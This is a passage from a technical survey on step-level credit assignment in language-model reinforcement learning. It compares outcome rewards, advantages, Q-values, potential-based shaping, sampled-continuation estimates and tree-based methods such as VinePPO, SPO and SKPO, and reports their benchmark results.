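Text poses a more basic problem because the state is the whole prefix. The last state contains nearly the entire response, so covering states amounts to covering whole responses. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss token-level preference training. The main gain of their theorem therefore disappears for language models at the token level. Covering whole responses can still be feasible, though. If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a policy that reproduces only its correct responses makes each of them $1/p$ times as common. That ratio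 is a manageable 8 if the model solves the prompt one time in eight, but a million if it solves it one time in a million. The basic conversion also needs coverage of every policy the learner might return. A more cautious variant, which evaluates each policy under the least favourable model consistent with the data, needs coverage of only the best policy.

The theorem also assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards. Correctness often works differently, because a single bad step can ruin a proof. Ren and Xie study the case in which a trajectory earns 1 only if every step succeeds. For any offline learner, there is a task of this kind on which its expected shortfall from the best policy is at least

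$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\right),$$

although the coverage ratio is at most 2. Getting the shortfall below 1/8 on all such tasks takes at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, or 262,144 for 20 steps. Near-random data almost never contain a success, and all failures look alike, whereas a few dozen trajectories with step grades would very probably show which action is right at each step. One can make the reward additive again by recording in the state whether any step has failed so far. But then the state "no failure after 19 steps" occurs about once in 500,000 trajectories, and coverage fails instead.

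This bound is a concern only when the data come from a policy that rarely succeeds. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently, still succeeds on 36% of its attempts.

Language model training usually collects fresh samples, so it falls outside the offline setting. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar positive result for learners that gather their own data, using about $H$ times as many episodes as a comparable method with step rewards. They also found two-step problems, with rewards described by $d$ numbers, where learning from step rewards takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes but learning from total rewards takes exponentially many in $d$. This is consistent with the positive result, because the number of episodes in that result grows with a coverage measure that can itself be exponentially large.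 The simple method of fitting rewards first can also fail online, because a wrong reward model may keep the learner from collecting the data that would correct it.

How much finer grading helps also depends on what a grade reports. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* covers the ground between one grade and many by dividing each trajectory into $m$ equal segments. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) finds that more segments hardly help if the learner sees the summed reward of each. If it sees only a yes-or-no verdict per segment, the bounds on the reward lost while learning contain the factor

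$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible step reward. When $H r_{\max} = 10$, this is 148 for one segment and 2.7 for five. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the contrast to larger state spaces. Marking an answer right or wrong is closer to the yes-or-no case, so these results are more favourable to step grades than the conversion theorem is.

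*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that, for an $n$-step chain with no redundant steps, training a judge of reasoning takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. This predicts a ratio of 6.7 for 20 steps, and the measured ratio on MATH was 4.8. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a judge trained only to predict final correctness must also learn information about the steps. The outcome has to depend closely on whether the steps are valid, and the judge must not be able to guess the outcome from a shortcut.

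### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Developers can estimate step grades from outcomes, without human graders, by having some policy $\mu$ finish the response many times from the end of each step. A step's reward could be the success rate after it, known as the *Q-value*. For text, this is the value of the new prefix, $Q^\mu(s_t, y_t) = V^\mu(s_{t+1})$, where $y_t$ now stands for a whole step. The reward could also be the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value before the step.

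The second result of Jia and colleagues is that the advantages of any fixed policy $\mu$ can replace the original reward without changing which policy is best. For text, this is because the intermediate values cancel when the advantages along a response are added up, leaving $R - V^\mu(s_1)$. The starting value depends only on the prompt, so the sum ranks responses to a prompt exactly as $R$ does. This holds even if $\mu$ is a poor policy. If it never succeeds from any unfinished prefix, every advantage before the last step is zero and the last step receives $R$.

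Q-values do not cancel in this way. Suppose a model writes a program in two steps, first choosing an algorithm and then writing the code, and the outcome reward is the fraction of tests passed. The model is equally likely to choose a fast algorithm or a simple one. If it chooses the fast one, its code passes every test 10% of the time and no tests the rest of the time. If it chooses the simple one, its code is equally likely to be clean, passing 80% of the tests, or sloppy, passing 60%. The value is then 0.1 after choosing the fast algorithm, 0.7 after choosing the simple one, and 0.4 at the start.

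| Program | Outcome reward | Q-values of the two steps | Sum | Advantages of the two steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, correct | 1.0 | 0.1, 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.3, +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Fast, buggy | 0 | 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | −0.3, −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Simple, clean | 0.8 | 0.7, 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.3, +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Simple, sloppy | 0.6 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1.3 | +0.3, −0.1 | +0.2 |

The best program is the fast, correct one, and the summed advantages rank it first. The summed Q-values rank it below even the sloppy simple program, because they reward a promising first step and then add a second reward for the result. In the counterexample Jia and colleagues use for their proof, a learner rewarded with Q-values ends up with a path worth 2/3 when one worth 1 is available.

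When the number of steps can vary, using Q-values as step rewards also encourages padding. If a prefix has a value of 0.9, each extra step that leaves the value unchanged earns another 0.9. Ten such steps followed by a wrong answer earn 9 in total, while an immediate correct answer earns 1. The extra steps would earn nothing if the rewards were advantages, which measure the change in value.

The guarantee for advantages weakens when they are estimated. The loss can reach $2H\sqrt{C}$ times the typical (root-mean-square) error, where $C$ is again a coverage ratio, plus the optimiser's shortfall. With $H = 20$ steps and $C = 4$, a typical error of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.8. This is a worst case, but it shows that small errors spread over many steps need not average out.

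### Potential-based shaping

The cancellation has a longer history in reinforcement learning. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalized for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which extra rewards are safe. Assign every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward of each transition, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the additions form a *telescoping sum*:

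$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

If finished responses have a potential of zero, this is $-\Phi(s_1)$ for every response to the prompt, so the best policy stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this condition on final states is necessary in tasks of finite length. Otherwise, training maximises $R + \Phi(s_{T+1})$, which also favours finished responses with a high potential. Setting $\Phi = V^\mu$ for unfinished responses and adding the outcome reward gives exactly the advantages of $\mu$.

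The same problem as with the bicycle can arise in text. In the earlier response about the sum of odd numbers, rewarding every rise in value and ignoring the fall at the miscount would give a total of 1.10. A response that went straight from the pairing to the correct answer would get only 0.50, so the model would get more reward for making a mistake and correcting it. Potential-based rewards can still be positive on individual steps of such a detour, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for loops, but the detour cannot raise the total.

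Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition changes the best policy in some environment. Other step rewards may still be harmless for a particular task. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the condition, which is based on the total step reward attainable after each action. At every point, an action that is best for the outcome must have a strictly higher total than every action that is not. If they tie, the two objectives can diverge.

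Keeping the best policy the same does not by itself make learning faster. In the program example, the model cannot yet write the fast algorithm well, so choosing it has an advantage of −0.3, and both outcome rewards and exact advantages initially push the model away from the best solution. If each step's credit is the sum of shaped rewards from that step onward, it equals $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so for a policy gradient, shaping amounts to choosing a baseline for each prefix. If a trainer instead gives every token the sum of all the shaped rewards, subtracting the group average removes $-\Phi(s_1)$ and restores uniform credit exactly.

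Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) says that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds. The disagreement matters little in group-based training as long as the same version of $\Phi$ scores all responses to a prompt within an update, because the telescoping sum is then the same for all of them.

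Rescaling is a more serious problem. If a trainer halved the advantages of the second step in the program example, the fast, correct program would total +0.15 and the clean, simple one +0.35, which reverses their order. Methods that normalise step rewards separately can do this unintentionally. *TACO* (2026), a method for training tool use, rewards each tool call for the change it makes in whether the model can answer correctly. Because it applies this reward with group normalisation, *TACO* presents the shaping theorem as an argument for the form of the reward rather than a guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) includes a similar caveat because it has no access to the true values.

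### When a step's credit is a causal effect

An advantage is a causal claim because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Zhang makes this claim precise by defining credit as the expected difference in reward between taking the actual action and taking a reference action from the same state, with the same rules for everything that follows. If an experimenter can restore that state, run both actions and finish each branch under those rules, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect.

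The credit a step gets depends on which alternative it is compared with and how the response is continued. The advantage is the special case in which the reference action comes from the model's own distribution and the model itself finishes the response. In the program example, choosing the fast algorithm has an effect of −0.3 relative to the model's usual mixture and −0.6 relative to the simple algorithm. If an expert who always writes the best available code took over after the first step, the effect relative to the simple algorithm would be +0.2.

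Recorded text may not determine even the sign. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin flip, which one can picture as an agent choosing between left and right. The agent goes left on heads and right on tails, and always earns a reward of 1. The log contains the choice and the reward but not the coin. Two different worlds produce this log:

| World | Heads: reward for left, right | Tails: reward for left, right | Average effect of left over right |
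|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | +1/2 |
| Second | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | −1/2 |

The worlds differ only in the rewards for choices the agent never makes, so no number of logs is enough to distinguish them. Returning to the situation after the flip and trying both choices would immediately show which world the agent is in.

This problem largely doesn't arise in ordinary text generation, because the prefix is the relevant state and the sampler picks the next token at random given that prefix, much like a randomised experiment. But independently sampled responses soon diverge, and the prompt is the only prefix a whole group is sure to share. Comparing alternatives at a later step requires sampling new continuations from that point. If the model uses tools, it also requires restoring files, web sessions and anything else the model's earlier actions changed.

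Even for plain text, feeding a prefix back into the model does not exactly reproduce the interrupted computation, and Zhang cites evidence that this can add noise to estimates of token credit. Zhang recommends measuring that noise by running branches that are meant to be identical several times. By the same standard, the outputs of critics and trained judges are predictions of credit until someone checks them against actual continuations.

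## Estimating a step's worth by sampling continuations

Continuations can do more than check a credit estimate, because a trainer can compute the credit from them directly. Stop a response at a prefix $s$, let the current model finish it $K$ times, and average the rewards:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

This is a *Monte Carlo* estimate, meaning one based on random samples. Repeating it at both ends of a step gives the step's credit:

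$$\hat A = \hat V(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V(s_{\text{before}}).$$

If four of nine continuations succeed before the step and seven of nine succeed after it, the credit is +0.33.

### Bias and error

$V(s)$ is by definition the expected reward of a continuation from $s$, and averaging $K$ continuations does not change that expectation. The expected credit therefore equals the step's advantage, even if $K$ is 1, and the average update is correct too. Trainers usually sample only at the ends of steps and give every token inside a step the same credit. A token's expected credit is then its advantage plus a shift that depends only on earlier tokens, and this shift averages out as it does under uniform credit. These guarantees hold only for averages, and they fail if a trainer keeps just the signs of the estimates or discards those below a threshold.

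The drawback is random error. With rewards of 0 and 1, the estimate for a prefix of value $p$ from $K$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.17 for nine continuations and 0.03 for 256, and halving the error takes four times as many continuations. A step's credit is the difference between the estimates before and after it, so it contains the errors of both. If a step raises the chance of success from 55% to 60%, detecting the change with a margin of two standard errors takes about 780 continuations from each of the two prefixes.

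The sampling error is zero when the outcome is already settled. If the model always succeeds from both ends of a step, one continuation from each end gives the correct credit of zero, while uniform credit gives the step $1 - b$. For a step that changes nothing, the mean square credit is $2p(1-p)/K$ with sampled continuations and $p(1-p) + (p-b)^2$ with uniform credit. In the earlier two-token example, the filler after A had a mean square update of 0.0625 under uniform credit. Sampling lowers this to 0.045 with $K = 1$, 0.0225 with $K = 2$ and 0.005 with $K = 9$. Two continuations per prefix give the same mean square update as a perfect critic used as a baseline.

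However, on a prompt where the model's chance of success stays at 50% and the baseline is 0.5, sampling a single continuation per prefix would double the mean square noise. How well a small $K$ works therefore depends on how much of a response the model writes after the outcome is largely settled.

### Where a response is decided

Several groups have resampled responses from models, without training them, to find where the final answer changes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this for every token in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 write one response to a question. At each position in the response, they tried every sufficiently probable token, sampled a batch of completions after each one, and had a second language model extract the final answers. They then weighted the answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them, which gave a distribution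 over answers at each position.

Bigelow and colleagues then looked for sudden jumps in how far this distribution had moved from its starting point. They accepted a jump if a statistical model with at least one jump was more than nine times as probable as a model with none. Many responses across seven tasks in four domains passed this test. In one response to a trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until token 34, where the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some decisive tokens were content words, such as the year in a sentence about the current date. Others were punctuation marks, or the choice between "that" and "who". They call all of these forking tokens, but work on training mostly uses that term for positions where the next-token distribution has high entropy, whether or not the answer depends on the choice.

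In *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024), Lin, Liang and colleagues search failed responses for the tokens that lead to wrong answers, such as the word "owed" in one solution. Sampling continuations at every token takes a lot of compute, so they also train two models, one on correct responses and one on incorrect ones. A token that is much more probable under the second model than under the first is likely to have caused the error, which can be tested by replacing it. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) reports such a test with its own method for finding critical tokens. The researchers took 100 incorrect responses to MATH problems, replaced candidate tokens in the early steps, and had the model finish the solutions. Accuracy rose significantly more than when they replaced random tokens.

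Longer reasoning is easier to study sentence by sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They picked ten MATH problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations starting just before it and 100 starting just after it. From the first set, they kept only the continuations that began with something different in meaning from the original sentence. They then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between these and the second set.

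Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, had larger effects than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. When the researchers used a cruder method, interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately, calculations changed the answer most. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already inevitable once the model has chosen a plan.

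The same distinction matters for credit. Suppose the model writes a certain sentence with probability $q$, and writing it instead of something else raises the chance of success by $\Delta$. The value before the sentence already includes the chance that the model will write it, so the sentence's advantage is

$$(1-q)\,\Delta.$$

A calculation with $\Delta = 0.5$ that the model makes 95% of the time has an advantage of 0.025, while a plan with the same $\Delta$ that it chooses half the time has an advantage of 0.25. An essential step can therefore receive almost no credit if the model already takes it nearly every time, which is appropriate because there is little left to reinforce.

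These studies also measure changes in the answer, which can differ from changes in value. Replacing one wrong answer with another counts as a large effect but leaves the chance of success at zero. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that reasoning models often bring back a deleted idea a few sentences later, and proposes a measure that keeps the idea out of the whole response. That measure helps identify which ideas an answer depends on, but plain resampling is the right estimate for credit, because a model that would recover the idea anyway loses little by omitting it once.

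These studies show that some tokens and sentences are decisive. They are poor evidence of how common such steps are in training, because the researchers chose problems or responses whose outcome was still undecided.

### VinePPO

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained models with credit estimated from sampled continuations. They first measured advantages on MATH problems for RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion). Most steps had an advantage at or near zero.

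In one example, the model must find $a/b$, given that $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ is purely imaginary. The model starts with a 40% chance of success, which does not change when it announces that it will expand the product. Once it has written out the expansion correctly, it always succeeds. The advantages of the five steps are 0, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. Uniform credit with a baseline of 0.4 would give all five steps +0.6.

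Next they compared the predictions of PPO's critic with reference values, each the average reward of 256 continuations from a prefix. The critic looked well trained by the usual measure of fit, explaining 70–90% of the variance in rewards, but for DeepSeekMath on MATH its predictions were off by 0.11 on average, against 0.03 for estimates from nine sampled continuations. Nine continuations would give an average error of about 0.14 for a prefix with a value of 0.5, so an average of 0.03 means that most prefixes were close to certain success or certain failure.

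The critic did worst on the comparison that matters most for credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training it did so about one time in five, the rate expected by chance, and it improved only slightly towards the end. A critic can predict rewards well and still fail this test, because much of the variance in reward comes from how hard each problem is, which doesn't distinguish between steps in the same solution. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a response, while those of the sampled estimates shrank. The researchers suggest that the critic had memorised the openings of solutions, which vary less than what follows.

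VinePPO replaces the critic with sampled continuations and otherwise leaves PPO as it is. From the start of each reasoning step, the model generates $K = 9$ continuations, which the trainer uses only to estimate values and then discards. Both models had first learned from written solutions. They then trained with outcome rewards on eight responses per question in each of eight passes through the data. That makes 64 responses per question for every method, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations. The accuracies, in percent, were:

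| Model and test set | Before training | RLOO | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.5 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

VinePPO beat GRPO by 5.2 to 9.6 percentage points and PPO by 1.2 to 4.9. The comparison with PPO is better evidence about credit assignment, because the two runs differ only in how they estimate values and the researchers tuned the shared settings for PPO. GRPO and RLOO started from PPO's settings with some further tuning for stability, so the settings may explain part of their deficit. PPO also beat both of them in all four rows, although its critic could hardly rank steps.

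The extra sampling made each iteration up to 5 times slower for RhoMath and up to 2 times slower for DeepSeekMath. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer steps for RhoMath and 2.8 times fewer for DeepSeekMath, so on the same hardware it took 3.0 and 1.51 times less wall-clock time, respectively. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than PPO.

Even very noisy estimates improved accuracy. RhoMath scored 18.1% on MATH with PPO, 19.9% with one continuation per prefix, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. One continuation probably helped because it is enough to give zero credit to steps where the outcome is already settled, and most steps were of this kind. Using more continuations also shortened the time to reach a given accuracy, even though each iteration took longer.

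It is uncertain how far these results carry over to current training. Both models date from 2024, and their best MATH score is 46.0%. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (Teng, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) reports training a model of the same size to 80.8%. The experiments also don't show whether GRPO would have caught up if it had used the extra samples to form larger groups.

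The solutions were also short, and the amount of extra text this method generates grows quickly with length. A response with $M$ equal steps needs $K$ continuations from the start of each step, and these average about half the length of the response, so the extra text comes to about $K(M+1)/2$ full responses. With $K = 9$, that is about 50 responses for ten steps. For a typical response in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, with 144 sentences as steps, it is about 650 responses, or 2.7 million tokens. If steps stay the same length, a longer response has more steps and longer continuations, so the extra text grows with the square of the response's length. Zhang gives an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME, which would mean roughly 80 million extra tokens per response.

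Sampling continuations at fewer points reduces the computation. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) does this and reports higher accuracy than VinePPO on GSM8K with less generation time. Tree methods waste less of the generated text by training on the branches too.

### Noise from re-feeding the text

VinePPO returns to an earlier point in a response by re-feeding the text up to that point, but Zhang warns that this replay is inexact. During generation, the software stores intermediate results for each token. Re-feeding the text recomputes them in larger batches, so the hardware adds numbers in a different order and rounds differently. This shifts the next-token probabilities slightly, sometimes enough to change which token the sampler picks.

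Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on GSM8K with three models, one of which was trained with GRPO. At tokens where the model's two most probable options were close, Matteson sampled continuations after the chosen token and after the best alternative. The difference between the average rewards is the token's credit relative to that alternative. Matteson ran the procedure three times with the same random seeds. The first run resumed from the stored state, the second repeated the first, and the third cleared the stored state and re-fed the text. Any difference between the first two runs is noise that re-feeding did not cause.

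In the main experiment, with 636 tokens and four continuations per option, re-feeding changed the sign of the credit (positive, zero or negative) in 33.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% when the first run was repeated. Across six configurations, the rate was 14 to 28 percentage points higher with re-feeding than with repetition. These figures include only tokens that had non-zero credit in at least one run. Counting only tokens with non-zero credit in the first run lowers the difference to 7–21 points.

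Most changes were to or from zero. In the main experiment, 3.9% of the estimates switched between positive and negative. The average shift was −0.011, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When software fixed the order of the additions, all three runs gave identical results at all 395 tokens in that test.

This is probably a minor problem for VinePPO. The runs used the same seeds, so they would have been identical with exact arithmetic. A tiny change in probabilities can change a continuation, which amounts to drawing a new sample from almost the same distribution. VinePPO draws new samples anyway, and noise that averages to zero does not bias its updates.

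The problem is worse for methods that select tokens. Matteson selected tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 in either direction, much as studies of critical tokens do. When the first run was repeated, 84% of the tokens selected in either run were selected in both. After re-feeding, the share was 68%. Even the repeated run selected a noticeably different set, so part of the problem is that four continuations are too few.

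The study covers one dataset, one inference program and one type of GPU, and only tokens where the model was nearly undecided. It included only one re-feeding run, so the variation between such runs is unknown. Matteson develops a tool for saving model states and discloses this as a conflict of interest, though the paper's preferred fix is other people's software.

### Wrong signs and skip-connected rollouts

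Teng and colleagues argue that sampled credit can be worse than uniform credit at practical values of $K$. They estimated the values of prefixes in groups of eight responses and compared each response with the others at the same position. With $K = 8$, the credit for early tokens often had the wrong sign, in some groups more than half of the time. The estimates were consistently better than GRPO's uniform credit only when $K$ was at least 512. In a simulation with eight prefixes of similar value, even 512 continuations gave less than a 50% chance of getting all eight signs right.

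This result does not necessarily contradict VinePPO's success with one to nine continuations, because the two methods use the samples differently. VinePPO compares a prefix with an earlier prefix of the same response. Teng and colleagues subtract the group average and divide by the group's standard deviation. Near the start, all eight prefixes have almost the same value, so most of the spread between the estimates is sampling error, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that error as large as a real difference in value would be. Frequent wrong signs are also less harmful than they sound, because an unbiased estimate of a very small advantage has the wrong sign almost half of the time and still gives the right update on average. Teng and colleagues' main results do not include a model trained on such token-level credit, so their evidence concerns the accuracy of the estimates.

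Skip-connected policy optimization (SKPO) estimates a value at just one point in each response. The model starts eight responses to a problem and pauses them all at the same random position, between one sixth and one half of the average length of its responses to that problem. The trainer keeps only the opening whose average token probability is closest to the group's median. It then shows the model this opening followed by the original problem, and the model writes eight solutions. Repeating the problem is the "skip connection", and it makes it easier for the model to ignore a bad opening and start afresh.

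The opening receives the average reward of the eight solutions, minus a running average for that problem. The solutions receive uniform credit, as in GRPO. With some changes to the inference software, a training step takes about as long as in GRPO. The estimate measures how useful the opening is as a note placed before the problem. This differs from the value of a prefix as defined earlier, because the model does not continue directly from the opening.

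On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SKPO averaged 42.5% over eight benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. Two GRPO variants that also use uniform credit, DAPO and CISPO, reached 39.5% and 40.9%, so uniform credit was enough to achieve most of SKPO's gain over plain GRPO on this model. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SKPO scored 24.1%, DAPO 22.7% and GRPO 18.9%.

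Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributes. These are averages over the six mathematics benchmarks for the Qwen model:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SKPO | 48.7 |
| Opening rewarded by one outcome instead of the average of eight | 46.6 |
| Problem not repeated after the opening | 44.5 |
| Pause alternating between two fixed positions | 40.1 |
| Most or least probable opening kept instead of the median one | 38.4 |

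CISPO averages 47.0% on the same six benchmarks. Averaging eight outcomes raises SKPO's score by 2.1 points, putting it ahead of CISPO, but the choice of opening and of where to pause has several times as large an effect. The responses were at most 3,072 tokens long, so these runs do not test the method on long reasoning either.

Teng and colleagues also looked for a difference in the reasoning itself. They took correct responses from models trained with SKPO, CISPO and DAPO, cut each one off at 100 evenly spaced points, and had a stronger model, GPT-5-nano, finish each partial response eight times. Between 20% and 50% of the way through, GPT-5-nano finished SKPO's responses correctly more often than those of the other two, for both the Qwen and the Llama model. SKPO had placed its extra reward in roughly the same stretch. The result shows that SKPO's partial solutions were more useful to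 a stronger model, but they may not be more useful to the model that wrote them.

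## Branching responses into trees and crediting segments

Unlike VinePPO, tree methods also train on the continuations they use to estimate values. The model writes several openings for a response, continues each in several ways, and may branch again later. This forms a tree with the prompt at its root and segments of text as its other nodes. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete response, so the method can train on it and also use it to estimate the values of the segments along the path.

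### Credit in a tree with four leaves

The estimated value after a segment $n$ is the average reward of the leaves below it:

$$\hat V(n) = \frac{1}{|L(n)|}\sum_{\ell \in L(n)} R_\ell,$$

where $L(n)$ is the set of those leaves. The segment's credit is this value minus the average for its siblings (all the segments that continue the same prefix, itself included) or minus the value of its parent. If all siblings have equally many leaves, the two rules give the same number.

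Suppose the model writes two openings, A and B, and finishes each twice. Both endings of A are correct, while B has one correct ending and one wrong one. The average reward is 0.75. Uniform credit treats the four endings as belonging to separate responses, so each opening appears in two responses.

| Segment | Average reward of its leaves | Tree credit | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 and +0.25 |
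| Opening B | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 and −0.75 |
| A, first ending | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| A, second ending | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| B, correct ending | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| B, wrong ending | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The two methods have the same net effect on the openings. Uniform credit gives opening B +0.25 in one response and −0.75 in the other, but both numbers multiply the same gradient because the tokens and their prefixes are identical. They add up to −0.5, the same as applying −0.25 twice.

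After the fork, uniform credit compares each ending with all four responses, while the tree compares it only with endings that share its opening. The tree gives the endings of opening A no credit because they made no difference to the outcome. In effect, the tree uses an estimate of the prefix's value as the baseline, which removes the noise that earlier tokens contribute.

Because the average over sibling segments includes the segment itself, the segment's expected credit shrinks, as in GRPO, by half if there are two branches per fork. If every fork has the same number of branches, the shrinkage changes only the step size.

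### Segment policy optimization

*Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO) describes one method for short solutions, SPO-chain, and another for long ones, SPO-tree. SPO-chain works like VinePPO but chooses its cuts differently. It marks every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9 as a *cutpoint* and ends a segment after every fifth cutpoint, because a prefix's value can hardly change across a stretch where the model was nearly certain of each token. In one solution, the model mistakenly multiplies the price of a maple tree by the number of pines, 600, and the digit 6 is a cutpoint. As in VinePPO, SPO-chain computes a segment's credit from continuations sampled at each boundary, using nine per boundary, but it gives that credit only to the segment's cutpoints. A *probability mask* leaves all other tokens out of the update.

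With RhoMath, SPO-chain reached 56.7% on GSM8K, compared with 53.4% for VinePPO and 45.7% for GRPO. On MATH with DeepSeekMath, SPO-chain roughly matched VinePPO using far fewer segments.

The 11-point lead over GRPO is partly due to the mask, which the researchers also tried on GRPO:

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Credit on all tokens | Credit on cutpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain | 55.0 | 56.7 |

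Segment credit adds 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. The mask alone brings GRPO slightly above VinePPO, although the mask contains no information about which steps helped.

For long reasoning, sampling nine fresh continuations at every boundary takes too much compute, so SPO-tree samples responses as a tree instead. The model writes six segments of fixed length, continues each with six more, and completes each of those six times, which gives 216 responses per question. If the three levels are equally long, this takes 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 segments of text, compared with 648 for independent responses. Each segment's credit is its value minus the average value of its siblings, and the trainer drops segments with zero credit. To avoid training on 216 responses to one question at once, the trainer spreads them over eight iterations, so some come from a slightly older version of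 the model.

The objective counts each segment once. The last level has 36 times as many segments as the first, so late decisions weigh up to 36 times more than they do in the gradient of the success rate. Repeating each opening once per leaf, as in the four-leaf example, would restore equal weights.

The main test of SPO-tree used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Training responses could run to 2,000 tokens at first and 4,000 later. Accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, depended on how much text the model could write in the test:

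| Limit on tokens in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the token limit rises. SPO-tree mostly taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, and hardly changed which problems it could solve when given enough tokens. GRPO again ran without the mask, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the tree.

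### TreeRL, TreeRPO, TreePO and TEMPO

Four other methods build trees for reasoning within one response. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) samples six complete responses and then branches from the two tokens in each where the model was least certain. *TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) branches every 384 tokens, eight ways each time, to a depth of three. *TreePO* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also uses segments of fixed length, but it uses the model's uncertainty to guide where extra branches go and stops unpromising paths early. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) introduces TEMPO, which samples an ordinary group of responses and builds a tree from the prefixes they happen to share, without forcing any branches.

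| Method | Credit before scaling | Saving from shared prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| TreeRL | Value minus the overall average, plus value minus the parent's value | 30 responses for 12% more tokens than 16 independent ones |
| TreeRPO | Value minus the siblings' average | No figure reported |
| TreePO | Reward minus the sub-group's average, at each depth | 22–43% of GPU hours |
| TEMPO | Uniform credit, plus the change in value where responses diverge | None, since sampling is unchanged |

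Wang and colleagues describe TreePO's credit rule, and the *TreePO* abstract gives the saving in GPU hours.

The credit rules can give different results on the same tree. In the four-leaf example, TreeRPO gives A's two endings zero credit. TreeRL gives them +0.25, the same as uniform credit, because its first term is uniform credit averaged over the leaves. TEMPO also keeps uniform credit on every token, and adds a second term only at the first token after a fork. This puts more weight on decisions where responses diverged, but does not reduce the noise on other tokens.

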